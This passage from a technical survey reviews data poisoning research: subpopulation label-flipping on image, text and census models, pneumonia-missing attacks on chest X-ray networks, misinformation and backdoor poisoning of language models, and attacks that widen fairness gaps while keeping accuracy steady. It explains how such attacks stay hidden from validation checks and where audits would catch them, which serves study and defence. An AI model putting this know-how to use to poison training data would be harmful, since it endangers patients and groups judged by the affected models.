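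For the fully trained UTKFace model, the fall in overall accuracy is large enough to notice. The five worst-hit clusters had an average of 38 training images out of 7,000, and lost 38.5 points at $r=1$. Accuracy elsewhere fell by 2.9 points. Under the same assumption about test shares, overall accuracy falls by 3.1 points, of which only 0.2 come from the attacked group, and the error rate nearly doubles, from 3.7% to 6.8%. The harm to other faces is surprisingly large for 38 false labels, and some of it may be variation between training runs.

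IMDB is the clearest case of damage confined to the group, with negligible damage elsewhere. The five worst-hit clusters made up about 1.1% of the training reviews, so their loss of 30 points at $r=2$ would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

*(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack that tampers with the training infrastructure and makes the model misclassify a chosen group of inputs, such as green cars. The attacker aims to keep accuracy high on all other inputs so that the model still passes standard validation checks.

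### Demographic groups and very small samples

Some of the annotated groups matter for fairness. In UCI Adult, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at $r=2$. If each percentage comes from a single model, the test set must have included at least 116 people from this group, because no smaller number produces both figures. With 116 people, errors would have risen from 10 to 27. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 points, so the 14.7-point fall is unlikely to be noise, even allowing for some selection.

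The largest loss on UTKFace is much weaker evidence. Accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. Jagielski and colleagues don't report how many test images this group had, but the damage was exactly 40.0 points at all three poison ratios, which would fit five test images with the same two misclassified each time. For three correct answers out of five, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%. If two equally good models differ on two images, both differences will favour the control a quarter of the time. The group could also have had 10 or 15 test images, but even then its loss would need stronger evidence than a loss in a group chosen in advance, because it was the worst hit of about 20 combinations of race and age band.

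This one group also dominates the averages. At $r=0.5$, the five worst-hit UTKFace groups lost 9.4 points on average, but one lost 40 and the other four averaged less than 2. At $r=2$, they lost 14 points, so the attack harmed larger groups when it used more poison. White people aged 30 to 45, for example, lost 15.2 points.

The model received only the pixels of each photograph, not the person's age or race. An attack on a group defined by age and race can therefore succeed only if the network's features partly distinguish its members from other people. The attacker in these experiments aimed only to raise one group's error, whereas other attacks directly optimise a measure of unfairness.

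### When a learner decides group by group

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms cannot resist these attacks. The theorem assumes two classes, data made up of $k$ separate groups, and a "locally dependent" learner, which assigns a single class to each group using only the labels within that group. The learner minimises its training errors, so it chooses the majority label in each group.

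Theorem 7.1 then states that for any training set of $n$ examples, there is an attack with at most $n/k$ poisoned examples after which the learner returns its original classifier with probability less than one half. If the smallest group makes up a share $w$ of the distribution, fewer than $2wn$ poisoned examples are enough with probability at least

$$1-e^{-wn/2}.$$

The attack copies every example in the smallest group and gives each copy the opposite label. With $k$ groups, the smallest has at most $n/k$ examples, so the attack adds at most $n/k$ copies. The group then has equal numbers of both labels, and the learner cannot distinguish the genuine ones. To change the majority, the attacker needs one more example.

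The second part of the theorem matters when groups differ in size. Suppose there are five groups and 1,000 training examples, and the smallest group makes up 1% of the distribution. Under the first part, an attack could need up to 200 examples, while the second shows that 20 will probably be enough. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that probability as 99.3%. The standard form of the inequality they use has $wn/3$ in the exponent instead of $wn/2$, which gives 96.4% but doesn't change the argument.

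How well the theorem describes real models depends on whether they make decisions for whole groups. Earlier theory by Vitaly Feldman shows that nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and some linear models with many parameters do, and suggests that neural networks may as well. Another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues provides some support. They used an existing attack designed to make a network misclassify 30 particular CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 13.4% of the images when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they came from anywhere in a class. Images in the same cluster therefore tend to be misclassified together, but the attack still failed on most of them, so the network is far from treating each cluster as a unit.

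Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the threat may be smaller in practice than the theorem suggests. First, a given algorithm and data set may not produce group-wide decisions. In their experiments, some groups were hard to attack, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even when poisoned examples outnumbered genuine ones by two to one. Second, the theorem covers only automatic defences. People could detect an attack by collecting a varied, carefully labelled validation set, but they would need to know which groups to include.

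### Tests of existing defences

In the same paper, Jagielski and colleagues tested existing defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. TRIM trains a model, discards the training examples with the highest loss, and repeats. SEVER does the same with examples that have an unusual influence on the model's parameters. The researchers gave both defences the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

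The table gives results for clusters of UTKFace images, with only the last layer of the network trained. Each cell shows damage to the attacked group, in percentage points, with no defence, with TRIM and with SEVER. The last column is the average of the other four.

| Poison ratio | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 | 13.0 / 2.3 / 4.5 |
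| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 | 19.0 / 13.8 / 9.3 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 | 33.0 / 12.3 / 17.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues stress how inconsistent the defences are. At $r=2$, TRIM removed all the damage to one group and none of the damage to another. On average, both defences reduced the damage considerably at every ratio, but part of that reduction is probably regression to the mean. These groups were the worst hit without a defence, so some of their measured damage was due to chance, and almost any retraining would have lowered it.

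Discarding high-loss examples can make the damage worse. In a small demonstration with three groups of 20 points, Jagielski and colleagues added 30 poisoned points to one group. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, learned to favour the false label in that group. The group's genuine points then had a higher loss than the poisoned ones, so TRIM removed the genuine points and kept the poisoned ones.

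On IMDB, TRIM had no effect when Jagielski and colleagues trained only the last part of the language model, and it reduced the damage by about 8% when they trained all of it. They also tried two backdoor defences that look for anomalous examples in the network's internal representation. On UTKFace at $r=1$, one of them, activation clustering, removed every poisoned image from the training data for the worst-hit group, but it also removed so many clean images that it discarded 25.7% of the training set in total. Damage to the group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points even though all the poison was gone, and damage elsewhere was 3.8 points.

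The other backdoor defence, spectral signatures, found 45% of the poisoned images in the same test, and damage to the group rose to 29.0 points. On IMDB at $r=2$, activation clustering found 45% of the poison and spectral signatures found 13%. Damage to the worst-hit group was 50.6 points without a defence, 47.7 with activation clustering and 51.7 with spectral signatures.

### Why some groups are easier to damage

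In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for properties that make a group vulnerable. They studied linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and used stronger attacks that choose the poisoned inputs as well as their labels. They measured how hard a group was to attack by taking the smallest number of poisoned examples that made the model misclassify at least half of the group and dividing that number by the size of the clean training set.

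They began with 1,430 artificial two-dimensional data sets, which contained 12,317 groups that a clean model did not already misclassify. When the two classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such data set, the hardest of four illustrated groups needed poison equal to 3.5% of the training set. Difficulty varied far more when the classes were well separated, and in one of those data sets the four illustrated groups needed between about 5% and 36%.

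The best predictor was a quantity they call the model loss difference. Let $L(h)$ be the loss of a model $h$ on the clean training data. The loss difference for a group is

$$\min_{h}\;\bigl[L(h)-L(h_{\text{clean}})\bigr],$$

where the minimum runs over models that misclassify at least half of the group. Rose and colleagues approximated it with a set of candidate models. A small value means that a model can get the group wrong and still fit the rest of the data almost as well as before. The attacker then meets little resistance from honest examples outside the group.

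Neither the clean model's accuracy on a group nor the group's size correlated strongly with how hard the group was to attack. If a group near the decision boundary is surrounded by other examples that the model classifies confidently, the boundary cannot move past the group without misclassifying those examples too. In one well-separated data set, the clean model perfectly classified two groups of similar size that lay about equally far from the boundary, but attacking one took half as many poisoned examples as attacking the other.

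The loss difference should also indicate how well an attack stays hidden, although Rose and colleagues did not measure that. It measures the harm to all clean training data, so a model can misclassify a group with a small loss difference without much damage elsewhere. The easiest groups to attack may therefore also be the ones whose damage shows up least in overall accuracy.

The same pattern held for 2,736 groups in UCI Adult, all of people earning at most $50,000. To look for an explanation, Rose and colleagues compared groups that the clean model classified perfectly and that each made up 1% to 2% of the training data. Groups were easier to attack when more of the people with the same attributes earned above $50,000, because those people's genuine labels already supported the prediction the attacker wanted.

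Even this property left much unexplained. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking the "not in family" group took poisoned examples equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100, while attacking the "unmarried" group took only 2%, or about 310. The two groups were similar in size and the clean model made no errors on either, so an evaluator could not have told from group sizes and accuracies which was more vulnerable.

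A linear model also differs greatly from the learner in Theorem 7.1, because it has one boundary for all groups and cannot take a majority vote within each. This may be why group size, which determines how much poisoning the attack needs in the theorem, predicted so little here. Rose and colleagues note that their findings may not carry over to more complex models, and that a better attack might change the measured difficulties.

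In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning attacks on neural networks that each targeted a single image. They used 100 aeroplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set, tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

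Images that a clean network classified correctly throughout training, across many random starts, were harder to attack. The average success rate was 94% for the least stable images and as low as 47% for the most stable ones, depending on the class the attacker wanted. Behaviour on clean data therefore predicted vulnerability better here than in the linear models. Xu and colleagues tracked predictions throughout training, while Rose and colleagues used the accuracy of the finished model. The attacks also differ, because misclassifying a single image needs only a local change to the decision boundary, whereas misclassifying half of a group may require moving much more of it.

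### How model size affects the damage

A larger network can draw a more intricate boundary, which should let it learn false labels for one group without changing its predictions for others. Jagielski and colleagues found some support for this in a test on ten groups of UTKFace images. Label flipping at $r=1$ caused 8.4 points of damage when they trained only the network's last layer and 23.5 points when they trained all of it. The network had the same number of layers in both cases, so the test varied how much of the network could change rather than its size.

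*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) compared different sizes directly in 1,626 poisoning experiments. The datasets were UCI Adult, CivilComments (internet comments classified as toxic or not) and CelebA (celebrity photographs classified by gender). Annotations defined all the groups. The attacker relabelled existing examples instead of adding new ones, so $r=1$ means half of the group's training labels were false and $r=2$ means two thirds were.

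Damage to the attacked groups was generally greater in the larger models. The table shows the percentage increase in average damage from the smallest model to the largest.

| Data | Smallest and largest model | $r=1$ | $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Logistic regression or small network; largest network | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | BERT Tiny; DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNet18; ResNet101 | 0% | 22% |

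The larger models also ended up less accurate on many of the groups, so their higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the greater damage. At $r=2$, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups in CivilComments.

The effect of model size was strongest for groups of intermediate size. One group had 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. At $r=2$, accuracy on this group fell by 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 points for BERT Medium. The test set should contain about 156 such comments, enough to rule out chance. After the attack, about 70% of all training comments annotated as mentioning Buddhists were labeled "toxic", so a model that predicts the majority label for each topic would call all of them toxic. BERT Medium came close to doing so, while the false labels hardly affected BERT Tiny.

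Model size mattered little in the largest groups, because there were enough false labels to change every model. The damage at $r=2$ differed between models by about 2 points in CivilComments and 1 point in CelebA. The smallest groups lost only 4 points on average in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small annotated groups do not work, because the models fail to generalise from the few false labels to the rest of the group.

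Two differences may explain why that conclusion seems not to fit UTKFace, where clusters of about 38 training images suffered heavy losses. Those images were 0.5% of their training set, while a group of 126 comments is less than 0.05% of CivilComments. The UTKFace groups were also clusters in a network's own representation, which are easier for a network to separate than groups that people define. Whether a group is too small to attack probably depends on both its share of the training set and how easily a network can separate it.

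How easily a model can recognise a group also seems to explain differences between the data sets. For groups that made up about 3% of the training data, the largest models lost up to 80 points in UCI Adult, about 35 in CivilComments and about 25 in CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because census records list a person's sex, ethnicity and education directly and a few words are enough to identify a comment's topic, while a network has to infer age or hair colour from pixels.

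The finding that larger groups suffered more damage is compatible with the work on linear models. Gupta and colleagues kept the share of false labels within each group fixed, so larger groups received more poison in total, while Rose and colleagues measured how much poison an attack on each group needed.

Damage to a large group is also harder to hide. At $r=2$, accuracy on a group of 5,541 non-toxic comments in CivilComments fell by 79 points on average. The group made up 2.1% of the training data. If it made up the same share of the test set, this drop alone would lower overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The 82-point drop on comments about Buddhists would lower it by less than 0.1 points.

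## Medical models that miss disease in one patient group or err on one topic

Medical data sets often record each patient's age and sex, so a researcher can attack one group of patients and measure the harm to all the others. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) does this with models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. As in the label-flipping attacks on other subpopulations, the attacker changes only labels, in this case always from "pneumonia" to "no finding", so that the model misses disease in the attacked group.

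### Flipping pneumonia labels in one group at a time

Kulkarni and colleagues used 26,684 frontal chest X-rays from a pneumonia detection challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The test set held 5,520 of these images, according to the study's count of patients in each group. The researchers attacked 17 groups one at a time: the two sexes, five age bands, and their ten combinations. For each group they flipped 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pneumonia labels in the training and validation sets, and left the test labels correct. They trained five networks for each combination of group and rate, with different training and validation splits. This produced more than 500 networks, all with the standard DenseNet121 design and pretrained on ordinary photographs.

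They measured missed diagnoses in two ways. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model clears, which is one minus recall for the pneumonia class. The false omission rate is the share of cleared patients who do have pneumonia. With $FN$, $TP$ and $TN$ for the numbers of false negatives, true positives and true negatives,

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP},\qquad \text{false omission rate}=\frac{FN}{FN+TN}.$$

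If 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia and the model misses 10 of them without raising any false alarms, the miss rate is 50% but the false omission rate is only 11%. The false omission rate depends on how common the disease is, so it is a poor way to compare groups with different rates of pneumonia.

Both measures need a threshold, the score above which the model reports pneumonia. Kulkarni and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They don't specify which images they used for this, though the choice of images can matter a great deal.

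### Which groups the attack harmed

Kulkarni and colleagues report that the attack worsened the model's performance on every group they targeted, although they leave out detailed results for patients over 80, who had only 50 test images. They present the miss rates as graphs and summarise them with a "vulnerability" score, $\nu$, which is the slope of a logistic regression that relates the flipping rate to the gap between a group's miss rate and the overall miss rate. A positive $\nu$ means the group's miss rate rises relative to the overall rate as the attacker flips more labels.

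| Attacked group | Training and validation images | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,247 | 3.91 |
| Men | 11,917 | 3.59 |
| Under 20 | 1,244 | 3.85 |
| 20 to 40 | 5,390 | 3.11 |
| 40 to 60 | 9,281 | 0.94 |
| 60 to 80 | 5,002 | 2.54 |
| Male, under 20 | 741 | 3.16 |
| Male, 20 to 40 | 3,004 | 2.19 |
| Female, under 20 | 503 | −0.18 |
| Female, 40 to 60 | 4,245 | 2.30 |
| Female, 60 to 80 | 1,994 | 2.72 |

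These scores probably do not measure how many more diagnoses the model missed. When the attacker targeted women, $\nu$ was 3.91 for women and exactly −3.91 for men, and the scores were also equal and opposite when men were the target and on two other data sets. A regression on the size of the gap between each group's miss rate and the overall rate would not normally give opposite scores, because women and men make up different shares of the patients. A regression on whether each group's miss rate was above or below the overall rate would give them, because one sex must be above whenever the other is below. A logistic curve also stays between 0 and 1, which suits a yes-or-no outcome but not a gap that can be negative.

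If this reading is right, $\nu$ indicates how reliably a higher flipping rate puts a group above the average, and a group that was already above it without any attack would score near zero. That would fit the patients over 80, who scored only 0.89 despite a large gap in miss rate, though Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the low score to the small sample. Under this reading, the negative score for men also doesn't show that the attack on women left men unharmed, because men would get the same score if their miss rate rose too, but by less.

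Group size explains only part of the ranking. Among the four age bands under 80, the smallest was the most vulnerable and the largest was the least. But women scored 3.91 and patients aged 40 to 60 scored 0.94, although the two groups had almost the same number of images. A likelier explanation is how easily the network can tell the attacked patients from everyone else. Men's and women's chest X-rays differ visibly, whereas a 41-year-old's X-ray looks much like a 39-year-old's, so correct labels for the 39-year-old help the network classify the 41-year-old.

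The harm also spread to similar patients. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 gave those aged 40 to 60 a score of 1.74. An attack on girls and young women gave them a score of −0.18, but gave boys and young men a score of 1.99. The test set had only 137 images of females under 20. If a quarter of them showed pneumonia, a miss rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

How much of the damage shows in the overall figures depends on the group's share of the patients with pneumonia. Males under 20 were 5% of the test set. If pneumonia was equally common in every group, a rise of 50 points in their miss rate would raise the overall miss rate by only 2.5 points. The same rise among women, who were 41% of the test set, would raise it by about 20 points. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that their attacks harm the targeted group without affecting overall performance, but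 this can hardly hold at high flipping rates when the targeted group is half of all patients.

### Tests on X-rays from other sources

Hospitals may use a model trained on poisoned data that they had no part in collecting. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore tested their networks on two large public collections of frontal X-rays, with 191,023 images from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC. They merged three of the collections' labels to approximate the RSNA definition of pneumonia and counted uncertain labels as negative.

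The bias mostly carried over from the RSNA images to CheXpert and MIMIC. After an attack on women, their score was 3.91 on RSNA, 3.18 on CheXpert and 3.12 on MIMIC. For patients aged 60 to 80, the scores were 2.54, 2.45 and 2.41. This age group made up 23% of the RSNA test images but about 40% of each of the other two collections, so the same poisoned model would affect a larger share of patients there.

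The attack on patients under 20 did not carry over to the two external collections, with scores of −0.87 and −0.08. Neither collection includes children, so the attack's effect on them outside the original data is untested. Sometimes the harm shifted to a neighbouring group. After an attack on women aged 40 to 60, the targeted women had a higher score than women aged 60 to 80 on the RSNA images, but a lower one on both external collections.

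### Ranking measures and threshold measures

Kulkarni and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, with ties counting as half. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients and needs no threshold, so a group's AUROC can stay perfect while the model misses every case in the group.

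Label flipping can cause exactly this. If the attacker flips a random share $r$ of the pneumonia labels in one group, a perfect learner that can recognise the group multiplies every score in it by $1-r$, by the same reasoning as for relabelled classes in federated learning. Here are invented scores for eight patients in the attacked group, with half of the pneumonia labels flipped:

| Patients in the attacked group | Scores from the clean control | Scores after poisoning |
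|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 0.90, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.41, 0.37, 0.33 |
| Without pneumonia | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

Every patient with pneumonia still ranks above every patient without it, so the group's AUROC is 1 before and after poisoning. But at a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rises from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the test set also has 72 patients from other groups, whose scores are nine copies of each clean score in the table. Overall AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.989, because a few of the attacked patients with pneumonia now rank below healthy patients from other groups. The overall miss rate rises to 10% and accuracy falls to 95%. Choosing a new threshold on correct labels helps only partly, as the model still misses two of the group's four cases. Youden's J would put the threshold just above 0.40, because a lower one would cause too many false alarms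 among the other patients.

When the attacker flips all of the group's pneumonia labels, the perfect learner gives everyone in the group a score of zero, so the ranking disappears too. A real network trained on limited data would probably lose some ranking ability well before all the labels were flipped. AUROC can also fall without any additional missed diagnoses, if healthy patients' scores rise and cause false alarms.

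The two kinds of measure can even rank groups in opposite orders. Kulkarni and colleagues tabulate a second set of vulnerability values, on a much smaller scale than the scores above. Among women aged 20 to 80, those aged 20 to 40 were the most vulnerable by AUROC, followed by those aged 40 to 60 and then 60 to 80. The order by miss rate was the reverse. An audit of patient groups therefore needs each group's AUROC as well as its miss and false alarm rates at the threshold doctors will use. A new threshold for a group may repair most of the damage if only the rates have worsened, but it can't restore AUROC if that has fallen too.

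### When false labels also set the threshold

A study of ordinary labelling errors shows how much the classification threshold can matter. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish dense from less dense breast tissue on about 192,000 mammograms. They grouped the images by the scanner's manufacturer, and a network could tell the three groups apart perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled the images of 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories as "not dense". They then set the threshold to give a 10% false positive rate on the validation set, once with correct validation labels and once with labels altered in the same way as the training labels.

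The table gives the percentage recall for dense tissue in the altered group, measured against correct test labels. The last row is a control in which the group was a random third of the images, which no network could distinguish from the rest.

| Altered group | Share of images | Clean control | Threshold from correct labels | Threshold from false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3 | 75.0 | 72.8 |
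| GE | 8.3% | 91.4 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5 | 89.8 | 51.8 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6 | 91.0 | 82.6 |

Recall fell by 17 points in the Fujifilm group and by less than 1 point in the other two. The Fujifilm group's false positive rate also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, so its accuracy dropped by only about 5 points. The group makes up 2.7% of the images, so this drop lowers overall accuracy by about 0.14 points. Overall accuracy hides the damage because it averages over the group's positive and negative cases and over all the groups.

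For Hologic, the false validation labels caused most of the harm. About a fifth of the Hologic images labelled "not dense" were actually dense. The network gave many of them high scores, and these counted as false positives, so holding the apparent false positive rate at 10% required a much higher threshold. The true false positive rate for Hologic was then only 1.2%, so nearly all the apparent false positives were correct detections. Overall accuracy would fall from about 91% to roughly 75%, which anyone with a correctly labelled test set would notice.

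When the network could not recognise the altered group, recall fell equally in all three random groups, and only when the threshold was set using false labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested the same idea on several medical data sets by relabelling 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. Performance did not fall significantly where a network had trouble telling the groups apart (an AUROC below 0.9 for predicting the group). As the groups became easier to tell apart, performance fell further in the group with false labels but mostly held steady in the other. When the MIMIC data were grouped by sex, the sex with unchanged labels also lost accuracy, possibly because the network learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer examples for each.

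### Whether a subgroup audit would find the damage

Kulkarni and colleagues did not test any method for detecting their attack, although their subtitle includes the word "undetectable". In their slides for a talk on the study, "undetectability" means selectivity, where performance falls for the attacked group but not overall. They also recommend subgroup analysis as a safeguard in the slides. A subgroup audit with correct labels would have found the damage in most groups, since the study measured it that way. Such an audit could easily have missed the damage for patients over 80, a group with 50 test images.

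An audit on the validation set would probably have missed the damage, as in the one-pixel attack on aeroplanes, because the attacker had altered that set too. If the attacker flipped every label, the validation set would contain no recorded cases of pneumonia in that group, so no one could calculate a miss rate.

But those missing cases can help reveal the poisoning. Suppose 20% of the 1,244 patients under 20 had pneumonia. Flipping the labels of half those cases would lower the recorded share to 10%, about nine standard errors below the original. Flipping 5% of them would lower it only to 19%, which could easily be chance. This check needs no trained model, but it requires a trustworthy estimate of how common the disease is in each group.

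It also requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that many data sets lack this information, but that an attacker can infer patients' age and sex from the X-rays with a neural network. An auditor could do the same. For models that outline organs or lesions in images, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) proposes an audit for group-specific labelling errors that does not need the correct outlines, which auditors often lack.

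### Language models poisoned on one medical topic

Poisoning can also damage a medical language model on one topic rather than for one group of patients. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University, in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, implanted false medical information in a popular training data set for language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's patient-safety summary *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 generated articles, which cost five US dollars to produce.

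The poisoned models still performed well on common benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, concludes from such findings that benchmark performance alone cannot be the main sign that a model is safe. Errors on a few questions about vaccines barely change a total score, just as errors in a small group of patients barely change overall accuracy. Multiple-choice questions may also miss harm that appears only when a model writes freely. To compare poisoned and unpoisoned models, Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge the generated passages without knowing which model had written them.

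The seriousness of the 4.8% increase depends on how often the unpoisoned model produced harmful text and whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 20% of the unpoisoned model's passages were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise the rate to about 21%, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 24.8%. Reviewers would need to read about 600 passages from each model to distinguish the larger increase from chance, and about 14,000 from each to distinguish the smaller one.

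The tiny share of poisoned data may also be a poor measure of how hard such attacks are. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If misinformation works the same way, adding more clean data would offer little protection. However, false claims about vaccines compete with much accurate writing on the subject, whereas ordinary text rarely contradicts what a model learns about an artificial trigger.

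### Losses in single subjects and the need for a truthful control

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a language model (Qwen3.5-9B) on false statements about either capital cities or the spleen. They trained a control model on true statements about the same topic, with the same amount of training. They tested both on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and broke down the results by subject. Changes below are in percentage points, and those for single subjects are relative to the original model.

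| False statements about | Overall, from original model | Overall, from truthful control | Anatomy | College medicine | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | −4.39 | −0.31 | −10.4 | −0.6 | −12.0 |
| The spleen | −8.01 | −0.21 | −15.6 | −9.2 | −2.0 |

Nearly all of the overall loss also occurred after truthful training, so its main cause was probably that further training made the model forget other things. The figures for single subjects include this effect. Losses were larger in medicine after false statements about the spleen and in global facts after false statements about capitals, which could suggest that the damage follows the topic. But abstract algebra, which is unrelated to either topic, lost at least 10 points in both cases. Anatomy has only 135 questions, so the difference between its two losses is seven answers.

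The averages still hid large losses, whatever caused them. Anatomy makes up about 1% of the exam, so its 15.6-point loss lowered the overall score by only 0.15 points. The model trained on false capitals scored 0.46 points higher overall than a model given only general instruction-following training, but 16 points lower on global facts.

Even testing a model on the false fact itself can miss some of the harm. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. With Gemma-2-9B, the rule picked the correct capital 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training. Picks of the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of the 26.4 points lost, and the rest came from picks of cities that the training had not promoted.

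Another experiment, with a Qwen model, replaced true statements about capitals with false ones, then tried to repair the damage by training on the true statements. The repaired models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but picked the right card in the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Clean models given the same extra training picked it 88.4% of the time. This result comes from three runs. When the false statements were added beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the models kept most of their ability to play the game.

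Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts that falsely claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, these models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected posts and one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the posts' figure of 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

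## Poisoning that widens gaps between demographic groups

The attacks on chest X-ray models were designed to raise errors in one group of patients. An attacker can also choose poison that maximises a fairness gap between groups while overall accuracy stays roughly steady. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* that an attacker might do this to profit from biased credit decisions, or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

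### How a gap can widen at constant accuracy

Suppose a lender's model judges 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group would repay a loan. The counts are invented.

| Group | Model | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | Approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Control | 50 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
| Women | Poisoned | 100 | 0 | 400 | 90% |
| Men | Control | 50 | 50 | 500 | 90% |
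| Men | Poisoned | 0 | 100 | 600 | 90% |

Poisoning raises the demographic parity gap from 0 to 20 percentage points without changing accuracy overall or within each group, so even breaking accuracy down by sex would not reveal the damage. All of the model's errors are now refusals of women it should have approved or approvals of men it should have refused.

A group's approval rate equals its share of truly positive people, plus wrong approvals, minus wrong refusals. Its error rate is the sum of wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If half of each group is truly positive and each group has an error rate $e$, the parity gap can reach $2e$ with no loss of accuracy. The maximum gap is 20 points for a model with 90% accuracy and 70 points for one with 65%. An attacker can therefore widen the gap much more when the model is inaccurate.

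### Early demonstrations

In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) optimised poisoned data to lower the ratio of an unprivileged group's approval rate to a privileged group's. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators expect this ratio to be at least 0.8. In the example above, it falls from 1 to 0.67.

The experiments tested the attack on artificial data sets of 2,000 points and on COMPAS, which contains the criminal histories of 6,167 people in Florida and records whether police rearrested each person within two years. On COMPAS, the attacks generally raised false negatives in the unprivileged group and false positives in the privileged one, as in the loan example. On the artificial data, most of the harm came from false positives in the privileged group, and false negatives in the unprivileged group fell.

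Solans and colleagues present these results only as graphs and describe the effect on accuracy as modest. But when the attacker had to optimise the poison against a substitute model, the results became erratic above about 20% poison, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Poison designed only to lower accuracy affected fairness much less. Mehrabi and colleagues also conclude that such poison is poorly suited to harming fairness, so testing a model with it does little to measure the model's resistance to poison that targets fairness.

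Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, attacked models trained to keep a fairness gap below a set limit. The attacker could choose how much to prioritize lowering accuracy or widening the gap. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, they added 211 poisoned examples to 2,111 clean ones and averaged the results over five runs.

The attack that came closest to staying hidden altered the features of the added examples and focused entirely on fairness. Under the loosest limit on the demographic parity gap, it raised that gap from 17.5 to 24.6 points while accuracy fell only from 88.7% to 88.3%. When it targeted the equalised odds gap instead, it raised that gap from 10.8 to 19.5 points, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.8%. An attacker who could only select genuine examples did much worse, widening the equalised odds gap by 1.8 points while accuracy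 fell by 9.7 points.

The test set had only 528 people, so the standard error of a single parity gap is about 4 points. Van and colleagues do not report how much the results varied across the five runs.

### Four kinds of model compared

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, compared attacks on naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies each person by the labels of the most similar training examples. Earlier attacks often relied on gradients, which decision trees and nearest-neighbour models do not provide. Chan and Tong's Proportional Fairness Attack needs no gradients from the target model. It uses a substitute model to find people whose predictions do not yet follow group membership, then adds training examples that push predictions to follow it.

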